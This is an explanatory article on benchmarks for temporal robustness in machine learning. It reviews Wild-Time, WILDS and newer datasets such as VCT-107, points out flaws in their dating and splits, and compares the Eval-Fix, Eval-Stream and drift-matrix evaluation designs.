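# Benchmarks for Temporal Robustness: Measuring How Machine-Learning Models Degrade on Future Data

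## What temporal robustness means and where its benchmarks came from

Temporal robustness is the extent to which a machine-learning model keeps its performance on data newer than its training data. Researchers measure it by training a model on dated records up to a cutoff, then scoring it on later ones. A benchmark fixes the records, the cutoff and the scoring so that different models are tested in the same way.

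A standard example uses portraits from American high-school yearbooks. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) trained a small neural network to label portraits from 1930 to 1970 as male or female. The network correctly labeled 97.99% of portraits from those years that were not used in training, but only 79.50% of portraits from 1971 to 2013. The later figure has a standard deviation of 6.23 percentage points over three training runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but accuracy almost certainly fell. These results alone do not show that changing fashions caused the drop, since the later portraits could simply be harder to classify.

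### Distributions indexed by time

Yao and colleagues describe the setting with a numbered series of timestamps, 1 to T. A timestamp is whatever unit of time the dataset attaches to each example: a year for the portraits, a three-year block for the hospital records in the same benchmark. Each timestamp t has its own probability distribution $P_t$ over pairs of an input x (a portrait) and a label y (male or female). Temporal distribution shift is a change in $P_t$ as t advances. The training and test distributions are mixtures of the $P_t$:

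$$P^{tr} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda_t^{tr} P_t, \qquad P^{ts} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda_t^{ts} P_t$$

The weights λ give the share of the data that comes from each timestamp, and each set of weights sums to one. For the portraits, T is 84. The training weights are zero for the 43 years after 1970, and the test weights are zero for the 41 years through 1970.

The two mixtures can differ only if their weights differ and $P_t$ changes from year to year. If $P_t$ were the same every year, the choice of weights would not matter. Shuffling all 84 years together and setting aside a random tenth for testing makes the two mixtures coincide, however much the portraits have changed, because the model has trained on examples from every year in the test. This shuffled split is the usual way to test a classifier, but it gives no information about how the classifier will perform on future data.

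Pooling also hides the problem by averaging a fixed model's accuracies across periods, weighted by each period's share of the test set. A test set with equal parts of old and new portraits would give the yearbook network an accuracy of roughly 89%, which is not its accuracy on either period.

Researchers therefore report two scores. In-distribution (ID) performance is the score on held-out examples from the training period, and out-of-distribution (OOD) performance is the score on examples from after it. "Out-of-distribution" here means only that an example dates from after the training period. Yao and colleagues explicitly allow $P_t$ to equal $P_{t-1}$, so the distribution need not change from one year to the next.

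Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). The "risk" is the loss one expects on a fresh example, and the average loss over the n training examples stands in for it:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Here θ are the adjustable parameters of the model f, and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong prediction. The formula contains no timestamps, so ERM treats a portrait from 1931 and one from 1969 as interchangeable draws from $P^{tr}$. With enough portraits, it tends to find a model that does well on $P^{tr}$. The model's performance on $P^{ts}$ depends on what the two mixtures have in common. The yearbook figures above are for models trained with ERM.

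### Three ways a distribution can move

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, a study of how neural-network designs hold up over time, separate three kinds of change.

- Covariate shift: the inputs change, while the probability of each label given an input, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays as it was. More sitters smile at the camera and hairstyles move on, but a portrait of a boy is still a portrait of a boy.
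- Label shift: the share of each label, $P(Y)$, changes. A research field grows, and its category takes a larger part of all new papers on arXiv, the preprint server.
- Concept drift: $P(Y \mid X)$ itself changes, so that the same input calls for a different label. Yao and colleagues give the phrase "neural network attack", which in a paper's title once pointed to computer security and later, more and more, to machine learning.

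These shifts harm a model in different ways. Under pure covariate shift, the old examples remain correct, but few of them resemble the new inputs. Under label shift, the category frequencies the model learned become outdated. If a title fits two categories equally well, the model picks the one that was more common in training, and that guess fails more often once the other category overtakes it. Concept drift is the hardest case for a fixed model because no single rule for mapping inputs to labels can be right in both periods.

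The kinds of shift can also overlap. Suppose the yearbook network relies on hair length. Once boys wear their hair long, the relation between hair length and the label changes, even though nobody would relabel any photograph. A change that looks like covariate shift in the pixels is then concept drift in the feature. Holzinger and Colletti describe the yearbook drop as consistent with both, and they observe that the kinds seldom occur alone in practice. A benchmark built from real records therefore measures their combined effect, and the size of a drop does not show which kind caused it.

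Older research uses other names, and uses them inconsistently. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) reserves "real drift" for a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ and notes that "virtual drift" has had many interpretations. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) counts a change in $P(X)$ as virtual drift if $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. Taken literally, that is label shift, because $P(X)$ can change under a fixed $P(X \mid Y)$ only if the label proportions change. Anyone comparing results across papers has to check which conditional distribution each definition uses.

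Researchers disagree about whether change is predictable. *Learning from Data Streams* defines concept drift as an unforeseeable change in the process that generates the data. This excludes seasonal changes, such as hotter weather every summer, which are part of the concept. A model trained only on winter data would do badly in July, but training on a full year of data would fix this. Yao and colleagues look for gradual change because they start from the premise that models might learn the trend in past shifts and extrapolate it. If the changes that matter are strictly unforeseeable, there is no trend to learn, and the remaining options are to use features that happen to stay predictive and to retrain once new labels arrive.

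### Natural time and artificial sequences

A natural time-stamped distribution consists of dated records whose differences over time come from changes in the world. The benchmark's designer chooses where to split the timeline and which records to keep, but doesn't control how 1975 differs from 1965. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* makes a similar distinction between natural streams, where data arrive in real time, and artificial ones, where someone processes a large existing dataset piece by piece. In an artificial stream, the inputs can shift simply because of the order in which the pieces are processed. Yearbook is an archive, so its data don't arrive in real time, but a benchmark presents the pictures in the order they were taken, and that order reflects how they changed over time.

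Continual learning, the field that trains one model on a succession of tasks, mostly used artificial sequences. Split CIFAR divides a collection of small images into non-overlapping sets of classes and treats each set as a task. Rainbow MNIST applies a series of transformations to pictures of handwritten digits. These tasks have no natural order, and a designer could shuffle them without making the benchmark worse, so they offer no trend to extrapolate. Continual-learning methods also have a different goal. They mainly guard against catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills as a model learns new ones, whereas temporal robustness concerns data the model has not yet seen. Yao and colleagues offer this difference as one reason why continual-learning methods did not outperform the others when they evaluated models on a moving stream.

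Shifts between places or groups also lack an order, since any numbering of hospitals, for example, is arbitrary. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts, supplied the mixture definition that Yao and colleagues adapted. Its components are "domains", such as hospitals or camera traps. Koh and colleagues call the problem domain generalization when the test domains are absent from training, as when a tumour detector goes to a new hospital, and subpopulation shift when the domains are the same and only their proportions change. A developer can, in principle, collect some images at a new hospital before installing the system there, but cannot collect next year's images in advance.

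### From data streams to Wild-Time

The oldest of these lines of work deals with data streams, where examples keep arriving and a model has to adapt as they change. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) reviews more than 130 publications and sorts the field into detecting drift, understanding it and adapting to it. The central problem is how to detect and respond to change, rather than how long a frozen model can be used before it fails.

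Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, is a famous case of failure. It used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Google's engineers had compared the 50 million most common queries with official figures from 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) found that the estimates accounted for 91% of the week-to-week variance in the national figures during the fitting period and 64% afterwards. The system missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic entirely. Google then refitted the model on data that included the pandemic, but the new version estimated that flu-like illness peaked at 10.6% of visits nationally in the winter of 2012/13, when the observed peak was 6.1%.

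Yao and colleagues cite this episode as an example of temporal shift, but they attribute the 2013 overestimate to the 2008 model, which Google had replaced in 2009. The 91% comes from the same weeks that Google used to select the queries, so part of the fall to 64% may be due to overfitting, the tendency of a model to match accidents of its training data. Held-out examples from the training period make it possible to separate overfitting from temporal shift. The apparent degradation also depends on the measure used. In 2012/13 the estimates still accounted for 90% of the weekly variance, because a correlation can be high even when the estimates are consistently too high.

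The severity of the failure is also disputed. *The Parable of Google Flu* cites news reports that the estimates were more than double the official figure, and calls the large errors mostly avoidable. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, think the system's reputation is worse than its record. Across US regions, they found a mean squared error of 5.8 in 2012/13 and between 0.27 and 0.55 in the other five seasons they examined. A simple correction using the previous three weeks of official and search data would have cut the 2012/13 error by 80%, so the model was still useful after it had drifted, provided it was updated with recent labels. Google closed the service in 2015.

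WILDS (Koh et al., 2021) brought real-world distribution shifts into a common benchmark, but only one of its ten datasets was split by time. In that dataset, which consists of satellite images of land use, the training data came from before 2013 and the test data from 2016 onward. The main metric was accuracy in the world region where the model did worst, so it reflects both time and geography.

They also tried a purely temporal split on Amazon product reviews but left it out of the benchmark because it reduced accuracy so little. A language model trained on a million reviews from 2000 to 2013 predicted star ratings for 2014 to 2018 with 76.0% accuracy. A comparison model trained on reviews from the later years was at most 1.1 points more accurate, so the earlier reviews seem to have covered most of what appeared in the later ones.

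Wild-Time followed in 2022 and focused on change over time. A workshop version of *Wild-Time* had seven datasets and nine training methods; the full paper has five datasets, six prediction tasks and thirteen methods. Besides the yearbook portraits, the datasets cover satellite images, hospital records (with two tasks), news headlines and the titles of arXiv papers. All of the data already existed. For example, Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues (2015) had assembled the yearbook pictures in *A Century of Portraits* as a resource for visual history, and used them among other things to train networks that estimate a portrait's date. Yao and colleagues added a single protocol for all six tasks, a software package and a leaderboard on the Wild-Time project page. Earlier studies of temporal shift had mostly kept to one application each, such as drug discovery or sepsis prediction.

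One condition for including a dataset was that performance dropped substantially between the training and test periods. WILDS had the same rule and excluded the Amazon reviews because of it. The rule makes sense for a benchmark meant to help develop better methods, since there must be a drop for a method to reduce. However, the results only describe cases where performance gets worse over time, so they can't be used to estimate how common those cases are.

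### The steps of a temporal evaluation

An evaluation starts with a time-stamped dataset and a split date, the last timestamp whose data may be used for training. The evaluator holds out some examples from each timestamp up to that date, a tenth in most Wild-Time tasks, then tunes and trains the model on the rest, using no later data. The score on the held-out examples is the in-distribution (ID) performance. The evaluator then scores the same frozen model on each later timestamp separately and reports the average and worst of these out-of-distribution (OOD) scores. Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance, and comparing the model with one trained on data from the test period helps separate the effect of time from that of harder examples. The evaluator can use a single split date, as in Wild-Time's Eval-Fix protocol, or move the date forward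 and update the model each time, as in its Eval-Stream protocol. Holzinger and Colletti also move the date, retraining at each step on all the data so far, and they arrange the scores in a drift matrix, a table with training cutoffs as rows and test periods as columns.

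## Choosing a time-stamped dataset

The choice of dataset settles much of what a temporal benchmark can show before anyone trains a model. Yao and colleagues selected the data for Wild-Time by three criteria:

- Natural shift. The records come from real applications, accumulated over time and carry timestamps, and it makes sense to train on the past and test on the future.
- A substantial drop. Models score much lower on the test period than on the training period.
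- Gradual change. Performance falls step by step between consecutive periods.

They asked for gradual change partly because other benchmarks already cover sudden shifts.

Since Wild-Time includes only datasets on which models get worse, it cannot show how common temporal decay is. Yao and colleagues strengthened this selection effect by choosing, for each dataset, the split date with the largest gap between the two periods. To estimate how often models decay, researchers would have to choose the datasets before measuring the drops, and include drops near zero.

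### Two datasets that Wild-Time rejected

In Drug-BA, a model predicts how strongly a candidate drug binds to a target protein. The records come from BindingDB, a public database that draws on patents, journals and laboratory assays. Yao and colleagues trained a model on records from 2013 to 2016 and tested it on records from 2017 to 2020. The correlation between predicted and true binding strength, which is 1 for perfect linear agreement and 0 for none, averaged 0.357 over the test years. A model trained on a mix of records from all years, including the test years, reached 0.724.

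Drug-BA therefore has a very large drop in performance. Yao and colleagues rejected it because the drop happened all at once, in 2017, and they required gradual change.

That diagnosis is weaker than it looks, because 2017 was the first test year and a model's score can fall at the boundary between seen and unseen data wherever that boundary lies. Something may well have changed in the database that year, since the number of records rose from 28,869 to 51,504. But when Yao and colleagues moved the split forward one year at a time, the average correlation stayed between roughly 0.26 and 0.38. Future data therefore seem consistently hard to predict in this task, which fits the results better than a single break does. The time axis on the plot of these results runs from 2004 to 2006, although the data begin in 2013, so it is hard to tell which result belongs to which year.

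Precipitation failed for the opposite reason, because the drop in accuracy on later data was so small that a better method could recover almost nothing. The data come from the weather service of Yandex, a Russian technology company. Each record has 123 meteorological measurements, a label for one of nine levels of precipitation, and a timestamp for a month between September 2018 and August 2019. A model trained on the earlier months classified the later ones with 46.08% accuracy, only 1.5 points below the 47.56% of a model trained on a mixture of all months.

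The gap is small even though the training months ran from autumn to early spring and the test months covered the summer. The model handled the change of season almost as well as a model that had seen summer weather. But a dataset that covers a single year can't separate the effects of the seasons from any longer trend.

Yao and colleagues were less strict with some of the datasets they kept. On the hospital readmission task, the model trained on all years scored 57.18%, lower than the 61.33% of the model trained only on the past, so the task has no gap by the comparison they used to rule out Precipitation. On Yearbook, they found that accuracy fluctuates and is higher for 1991 to 1996 than for 1981 to 1986, which is hard to call a gradual decline. They also acknowledge that some shifts in the benchmark are sudden and that they could not identify the reasons.

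The Wild-Time software package from Yao and colleagues still offers the drug data alongside the official datasets, so it is worth checking which datasets a result "on Wild-Time" covers.

### What the accepted datasets contain

| Dataset | Input | Label | Period | Examples | Timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | Gray portrait, 32 × 32 pixels | Male or female | 1930–2013 | 37,189 | Year of the portrait |
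| FMoW-Time | Color satellite image, 224 × 224 pixels | One of 62 land uses | 2002–2017 | 141,696 | Year of the image |
| MIMIC-IV | Diagnosis and treatment codes for one admission | Readmission within 15 days, or death in hospital | 2008–2019 | 270,617 | Three-year block |
| HuffPost | News headline | One of 11 news categories | 2012–2018 | 63,907 | Year of the article |
| arXiv | Title of a paper | One of 172 subject categories | 2007–2022 | 2,057,952 | Year of the last update |

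The sizes in the table are sums of the yearly counts in the appendix to Yao and colleagues' paper. Other figures are also in use. For Yearbook, the paper gives 37,921, 37,189 and 33,431 in different places. The largest is the size of the original collection, Portraits, which starts in 1905. Removing the 732 portraits from before 1930 leaves 37,189. The text gives 33,431 as the number of portraits from 1930 to 2013, but that figure includes only the nine-tenths of each year's portraits that Yao and colleagues set aside for training.

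Similar slips explain the other conflicts. The text lists 216,487 records for MIMIC-IV, which excludes the fifth of each block reserved for testing. The overview figure lists 118,886 images for FMoW-Time, which excludes 22,810 held-out images from before 2013.

The reported split sizes for Yearbook are inconsistent. For the fixed split, the appendix lists 14,901 training, 1,677 held-out and 21,439 test portraits, a total of 38,017, which is 828 more than the dataset contains. The yearly counts imply that 1970 also has 828 portraits, so the table places that year in both the training and the test period. According to the text, the test period starts in 1971. If the experiments followed the table, the model was trained on most of the portraits from one of its 44 test years, which would raise its average slightly.

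### Yearbook

Ginosar and colleagues collected the Portraits dataset from the yearbooks of 128 American high schools in 27 states. Yao and colleagues reduced the pictures from 96 × 96 to 32 × 32 pixels to make them faster to download and read, and dropped the years before 1930 because those years had few examples.

Yearbook photos have very reliable dates, since each yearbook belongs to a particular school year and nobody revises it later. Over the decades, hairstyles change, glasses become more popular and more sitters smile. But a collection from 128 schools is unlikely to have every school in every year, so part of the shift could come from which schools are present. Photographic equipment also improved over the century. Accurate dates alone do not separate changes in fashion from changes in the sample or the equipment.

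Sparse years are a further problem. The test period from 1971 to 2013 has about 480 portraits per year. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of a single year's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{480}} \approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 percentage points, before counting any variation between training runs. Small wiggles in a plot of accuracy by year therefore mean little.

The early years of a dataset can have too few examples for a reliable test. Holzinger and Colletti kept the portraits from before 1930 and evaluated 21 models trained only on portraits from 1905. Every in-distribution accuracy they list for that year is a multiple of ten percent, which suggests that they had only a handful of portraits to test on. The scores ranged from 40% to 70%, but we can't learn much about the models from so small a test.

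Yao and colleagues warn that Yearbook's binary gender task excludes nonbinary people and may misgender transgender people. They present the dataset as a way to study changes in appearance, and the results should not be taken as support for deploying gender classifiers.

### FMoW-Time

Functional Map of the World contains satellite images taken in more than 200 countries between 2002 and 2018. Each image shows a building or a piece of land, and the label gives its purpose, such as a park or a residential area. Construction and environmental change alter how these places look from above.

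The timestamp is sound because it records the year a satellite took the picture. The problem is how the images were divided. Yao and colleagues started from the WILDS version, whose partitions share no locations. For years before 2013, they took training images from the WILDS training partition and held-out images from its two in-distribution partitions. For 2013 onward, they used the WILDS partitions for out-of-distribution validation and testing, randomly assigning 90% of each year's images to training and holding out the other 10%.

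As a result, the held-out images from before 2013 show only places that are absent from the training images. Images from 2013 onward are split at random, so the same place can appear in both the training and held-out sets, and a model may find the held-out images of familiar places easier to classify.

If a researcher trains a second model on the later images for comparison, its training data may include the test locations. Its advantage would then come partly from geography and partly from having newer data. A model trained on the early years and tested on the late ones is not affected, since the places in both its held-out set and its test set are absent from its training data.

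The number of images also drops abruptly, from 27,842 in 2012 to 3,850 in 2013, probably because the later partitions cover fewer locations rather than because satellites took fewer pictures. The mix of countries and land uses could also differ. These differences matter because the drop in score is small, from 58.07% on the held-out images to 54.07% on the later years with ordinary training. Before attributing those four points to time, a researcher should compare the share of images from each region and category on either side of 2013.

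The training data are also more recent than the label "2002 to 2012" suggests, because 74% of the images come from the last three of those years. A model trained on the whole period learns mostly from pictures taken shortly before the cutoff, so we can infer little from its results about how a model trained on images from the early 2000s would perform.

### arXiv

The arXiv dataset is by far the largest in Wild-Time and has the least reliable dates. A model predicts a paper's primary category from its title alone. The correct category for a title can change over the years as terms such as "neural network attack" move from one field to another.

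Yao and colleagues sorted the papers by the date of their last update, so a paper posted in 2008 and revised in 2019 counts as a 2019 paper. This affects the yearly totals, which go from 146,167 papers in 2007 to 69,400 in 2008, 229,161 in 2009 and 56,295 in 2010.

Submissions to arXiv did not fluctuate like this. The repository passed 500,000 papers in October 2008 and had reached one million by January 2015, the latter figure coming from a Cornell notice reprinted by Princeton University (2015). It therefore added about 500,000 papers in a little over six years, an average of 80,000 a year. Because submissions were growing, the 2009 total was probably below that average. At least about 150,000 of the papers that Wild-Time dates to 2009 must therefore be older.

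The total for 2015 shows a similar spike, at 215,533 papers, compared with 88,332 in 2014 and 134,092 in 2016. Mass edits to old records would produce this pattern, although that is a guess. The total drops to 99,739 in 2022 because Wild-Time came out that year and its data cover only part of it.

The totals for some years are directly comparable. The 2014 figure for new submissions comes from the same Princeton notice, and the 2018 figure from arXiv's annual update, as reported by Inist (2019), a French institute for scientific information.

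| Year | Papers in Wild-Time, by last update | New submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 88,332 | More than 97,000 |
| 2017 | 123,361 | 123,523 |
| 2018 | 137,657 | 140,616 |

The close match in 2017 and 2018 does not prove that the dates in those years are right. Some 2017 papers moved to later years when their authors revised them, and some older papers moved into 2017, so the total can stay almost the same while the papers counted in it change.

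Dating papers by update rather than original submission can make them look newer than they are, but never older. A time split can therefore place papers from the training years in the test period, but it cannot place papers first posted after the split date in the training set. The old papers in the test period make the measured drop in performance too small.

The size of the error depends on the share q of test papers that really date from the training years. If the model classifies those papers as accurately as other held-out papers from the training years, then

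$$\text{measured drop} = (1 - q) \times \text{true drop}.$$

Ordinary training scored 53.78% on held-out papers and 45.94% on the test period, a drop of 7.84 points. If a fifth of the test papers were old, the true drop would be 7.84 / 0.8, or 9.8 points. The actual fraction is unknown, so this example only illustrates the direction and rough scale of the error.

Wrong dates also mix up the order of papers within the training period. The papers filed under 2009 come from many different years, so a method that learns from one year at a time, or tries to detect a trend, could look ineffective on arXiv even if it works on properly dated papers. The split is also unstable, because a paper's year can change when its author revises it. Two people who download the metadata at different times will get different training and test sets.

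This is easy to fix because an arXiv identifier encodes the year and month of submission. For example, the identifier of a paper submitted in January 2009 starts with 0901. The metadata that Yao and colleagues used include the identifiers and the version history, which anyone can use to assign the papers to the right years.

### HuffPost and MIMIC-IV

The HuffPost dataset pairs Huffington Post headlines with their articles' news categories. One technology headline is about an app from Mitt Romney's presidential campaign, and a later one is about a Tesla crash. The original collection has about 200,000 headlines in 41 categories. Yao and colleagues kept only the 11 categories that appear in every year from 2012 to 2018, leaving 63,907 headlines.

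This filter removes categories that appear or vanish, which are among the most drastic changes a news classifier has to handle, but it also ensures that a model could in principle classify every test headline correctly. Yao and colleagues describe no such filter for arXiv, where a model trained through 2016 cannot predict a category that opened later. They motivate the news dataset with the growing polarization of American politics, but politics is not among the 11 categories the filter kept.

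MIMIC-IV contains records from a single hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A model takes a list of codes for the diagnoses and treatments of one admission and predicts either whether the patient returned within 15 days or whether the patient died in the hospital.

To protect patients' privacy, the records give the year of admission only as a three-year block. Twelve years of data therefore have only four timestamps, two for training and two for testing. Two test points can show that performance fell, but not whether it fell steadily. The benchmark also cannot show changes within a block, so a treatment introduced in 2014 and another introduced in 2016 appear to start at the same time.

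Yao and colleagues describe the codes as ICD-9, the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, but American hospitals switched to the tenth revision in October 2015, in the middle of the first test block. Depending on how the preprocessing handled the new codes, some of the measured drop could reflect the new coding system rather than changes in patients or medicine.

It is also unclear who the patients are. Yao and colleagues refer to 53,150 records of intensive-care patients, but their download instructions list only general hospital tables, and 270,617 admissions would be about five per record. The data therefore probably include ordinary admissions as well. Users must complete a training course and sign an agreement before they can download the files and check.

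### Newer and larger sources

Amazon Reviews 2023 is much larger than any dataset in Wild-Time. According to Holzinger and Colletti, it has 571.54 million reviews in 33 product categories, from May 1996 to September 2023. Each review has a timestamp, so researchers can divide the data into periods of any length. Holzinger and Colletti took a sample of 300,000 reviews from seven categories, divided 2014 to 2023 into half-years, and trained models to predict the star rating from the text.

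A dataset that fails the requirement of a substantial drop under one measure may pass it under another. WILDS left out an earlier set of Amazon reviews because accuracy hardly fell over time. In the newer data used by Holzinger and Colletti, the average error on future reviews was 5% to 18% higher, depending on the model, than on held-out reviews from the end of the training period. They measured squared error and gave each star rating equal weight, so the rarer low ratings counted as much as five-star ratings. The years and models also differ from those in WILDS, so the measure may not explain the whole difference.

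Holzinger and Colletti also used a newer copy of the arXiv metadata, with 2,866,787 titles and abstracts. They kept seven subject categories and let a paper belong to several of them. Their series runs from 2000 to 2025, starting seven years before the earliest date in Wild-Time. This suggests they dated papers by submission, which would avoid the problem with updates.

Until recently, there was little time-stamped material for everyday images. In 2025, *Temporal Dynamics in Visual Data*, by Pégeot, Feillet and colleagues, introduced VCT-107, a set of 951,176 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr in 107 classes, including animals, plants, food, vehicles and household objects. The pictures fall into five two-year periods, from 2007–2008 to 2019–2020, with a one-year gap between periods to keep them distinct.

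To build the dataset, Pégeot and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o for popular types of things within nine topics, which gave 439 candidate classes. They downloaded nearly 11 million pictures and grouped similar ones using DinoV2, a pretrained image network. Annotators then judged whether the groups showed the right class. A picture entered the test set only if all three annotators agreed on it.

Unlike Yao and colleagues, they did not require a drop in performance, so the dataset includes classes that barely change, which makes the comparison between classes informative. With 200 training pictures per class and period, a classifier built on DinoV2 lost 3.8% of its accuracy on average when tested on a different period. Human-made objects changed the most and natural ones, such as animals, the least. A benchmark made up only of phones and cars would have shown a larger average drop.

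The selection process introduced bias, though. Pégeot and colleagues labeled the pictures from 2020 first, because that year had the fewest, and kept the 125 classes with the most usable pictures, which later checks reduced to 107. Objects that people photographed in 2007 but no longer in 2020 had little chance of being included. Grouping the pictures with DinoV2 may also have favored images that this network handles well, which would inflate its scores.

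The timestamps in VCT-107 record when someone uploaded a picture, which can be long after it was taken. A photograph from 1985 that was scanned and uploaded in 2019 counts as a picture from 2019. The dataset is therefore better suited to studying what a photo site receives than how objects changed. Pégeot and colleagues removed near-duplicates only among pictures from the same year, so a picture uploaded in both 2008 and 2017 could appear in both the training and test data. For copyright reasons, they distribute links instead of image files. As users delete photographs, later researchers will get a smaller and possibly different dataset.

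### A checklist for a candidate dataset

Most of these faults are detectable before any training. A researcher considering a new dataset can go through the following checks:

1. Find out which event the date records, such as the creation, publication, upload or last edit of an item. If the date can change later, look for one that can't.
2. Plot the number of examples per timestamp and compare it with an independent count if one exists. Look for the cause of every sudden jump.
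3. Calculate the standard error for the smallest test period. At 80% accuracy, 100 examples give a standard error of 4 percentage points, which is too much to detect a drop of 5 points with any confidence.
4. List whatever else changes at the split date, including the source of the records, the places they cover, the equipment and the coding system.
5. Check that every label exists in both periods and keeps the same definition.
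6. Search for duplicates across periods as well as within them. If the same people or places recur, treat them the same way in every split under comparison.
7. Count the timestamps. One or two on each side allow a before-and-after comparison, but a trend needs more. Seasonal data need at least one full cycle in the training period.
8. Add up the training, held-out and test examples. If the sum exceeds the size of the dataset, some examples are in more than one set.
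9. Save a fixed copy of the data, or at least the identifiers and dates, so that others can reproduce the split.
10. Keep a record of the datasets considered and rejected, with the reasons. If a drop in performance was a condition for inclusion, report that next to the results.

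## Choosing the split date and the evaluation windows

The measured drop in performance depends on the split date. Splitting after 1970 tests the yearbook network on 43 years of changing fashion, while splitting after 2005 would test it on eight. The evaluator must also choose how many later timestamps to test on and where the tuning data come from. Wild-Time has two protocols, one with a single split date and one with a split date that moves.

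### Eval-Fix

Eval-Fix, the main protocol in Wild-Time, uses a single split date. Yao and colleagues tune a model by comparing settings on held-out examples from the training period, and they repeat this three times with different examples held out. They then train the final model with the best settings, using three random seeds, and score it on every example from each later timestamp.

This setup imitates a system that a developer trains once and then leaves alone, such as a classifier built into a camera. It takes little compute because each method needs only one final model per seed.

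The in-distribution score also comes from a held-out tenth of the training period, which the appendix calls a validation set. If the same examples guided the tuning, the score is slightly too high, and so is the drop. Holding out separate examples for tuning and for the score would avoid this.

### Eval-Stream

In Eval-Stream, the evaluator trains a model on data from the first timestamp and tests it on the next K timestamps. The evaluator then updates the model with data from the second timestamp, tests it on the K timestamps after that, and continues until the data run out.

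| Dataset | Eval-Fix training period | Eval-Fix test period | K in Eval-Stream | Cutoffs with a full window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 10 years | 74 |
| FMoW-Time | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 6 years | 10 |
| MIMIC-IV | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 1 three-year block | 3 |
| HuffPost | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 3 years | 4 |
| arXiv | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 6 years | 10 |

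The last column is the number of timestamps minus K. At any later cutoff, the window runs past the end of the data. For FMoW-Time, this already happens at the Eval-Fix split date, because only five years remain after 2012.

Yao and colleagues intend Eval-Stream to imitate ordinary development, in which a team updates its model often and needs it to work in the near future. The protocol assumes that labels for the current timestamp are available at each update. For a team that retrains every year, the score one year ahead matters most, and the scores further out show how well the model would perform if the team skipped some updates.

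Yao and colleagues describe Eval-Fix as a special case of Eval-Stream, with one cutoff and a window that extends to the end of the data. The windows fit this description, but the two protocols train the models differently. In Eval-Fix, the yearbook network gets 3,000 training updates, each a small adjustment of its parameters based on a batch of 32 portraits. In Eval-Stream, it gets 100 updates per year, or 4,100 by the end of 1970. The arXiv model gets 6,000 updates in Eval-Fix and 10,000 by the end of 2016 in Eval-Stream, while the hospital models get 3,000 in Eval-Fix and only 1,000 by the end of 2013 in Eval-Stream. A difference in results between the two protocols at the same cutoff can therefore come from the amount and order of training.

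### The drift matrix

A drift matrix shows the results for every combination of training cutoff and test period. Holzinger and Colletti divide the timeline into periods and define each entry as

$$M_{ij} = \text{perf}(f_i, D_j),$$

where $f_i$ is the model trained on data through period i, $D_j$ is the data from period j, and perf is a measure such as accuracy. The following matrix is invented. It covers five years, and its entries are accuracies in percent.

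| Trained through | Tested on year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 90 | 86 | 80 | 70 | 74 |
| Year 2 | – | 91 | 87 | 78 | 80 |
| Year 3 | – | – | 88 | 82 | 83 |
| Year 4 | – | – | – | 84 | 85 |
| Year 5 | – | – | – | – | 89 |

The diagonal, from 90 to 89, has the scores on held-out examples from the last training year. Cells to the right of it are scores on future data. Holzinger and Colletti also fill the cells to the left, to check that a model still handles the older periods it trained on. Their plots run upward from the bottom left, so the earliest cutoff is at the bottom.

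Eval-Fix uses one row. With a split after year 2, the test scores are 87, 78 and 80. Eval-Stream with K = 2 uses the two cells to the right of each diagonal entry, such as 86 and 80 in the first row and 87 and 78 in the second. The fourth row has only one cell left.

Each column shows how models with different training cutoffs perform on the same data. On year 4, the accuracies are 70, 78, 82 and 84, so newer training data helps. But 84 is the lowest score on the diagonal, which suggests that year 4 is difficult even for a model trained on it. An evaluator who saw only the first row could mistake the whole drop to 70 for an effect of the model's age. That model then improves to 74 in year 5, although it is a year older.

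The cells can also differ in precision. Holzinger and Colletti set aside 30% of each period for testing and train on the rest. A diagonal cell uses only that 30%, while a future cell uses the whole period because the model has seen none of it. If the periods are equally large and the accuracies similar, a diagonal cell's standard error is about 1.8 times that of a future cell.

A full matrix with n periods requires n trained models and gives n(n − 1)/2 future cells. Holzinger and Colletti divided Amazon reviews into 20 half-years, so a full matrix requires 20 models per architecture, or 60 with their three seeds, and gives 190 future cells. Training takes nearly all the extra compute, so there is little reason to leave out test periods once the models are trained.

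### Training on one period or on all data so far

The models in the rows of the invented matrix are trained cumulatively, as in Holzinger and Colletti's study. The model for year 3 trains on years 1, 2 and 3 together. This resembles the practice of a team that keeps its old data and retrains from scratch.

The disadvantage is that later models train on more data as well as newer data. In FMoW-Time, a model trained through 2007 would have 11,295 images, and one trained through 2012 would have 76,863. If the later model does better on images from 2015, the reason could be that it had more data or that its data was newer.

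Training each model on a single period removes the older data, but the periods may still contain different amounts of data. In FMoW-Time, the 2007 training set has 1,338 images and the 2012 set has 21,404. An evaluator can isolate the effect of age by drawing the same number of examples for each model. Models trained this way will usually be weaker than the ones a team would deploy, so the results are more useful for explaining a drop in performance than for predicting one.

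A third option is to continue training the previous model on each new period. Such a model has seen all the old data, but the most recent updates influence it most. Yao and colleagues describe training in Eval-Stream as incremental, although they define the matrix entries as scores for a model trained on timestamp i. They also say they apply ERM to every timestamp. If that means training only on the newest data, ERM in Eval-Stream is the same procedure as fine-tuning, which they list as a separate method.

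Anyone publishing a drift matrix should therefore state which data each row uses and whether training starts from scratch.

### How Wild-Time chose its split dates

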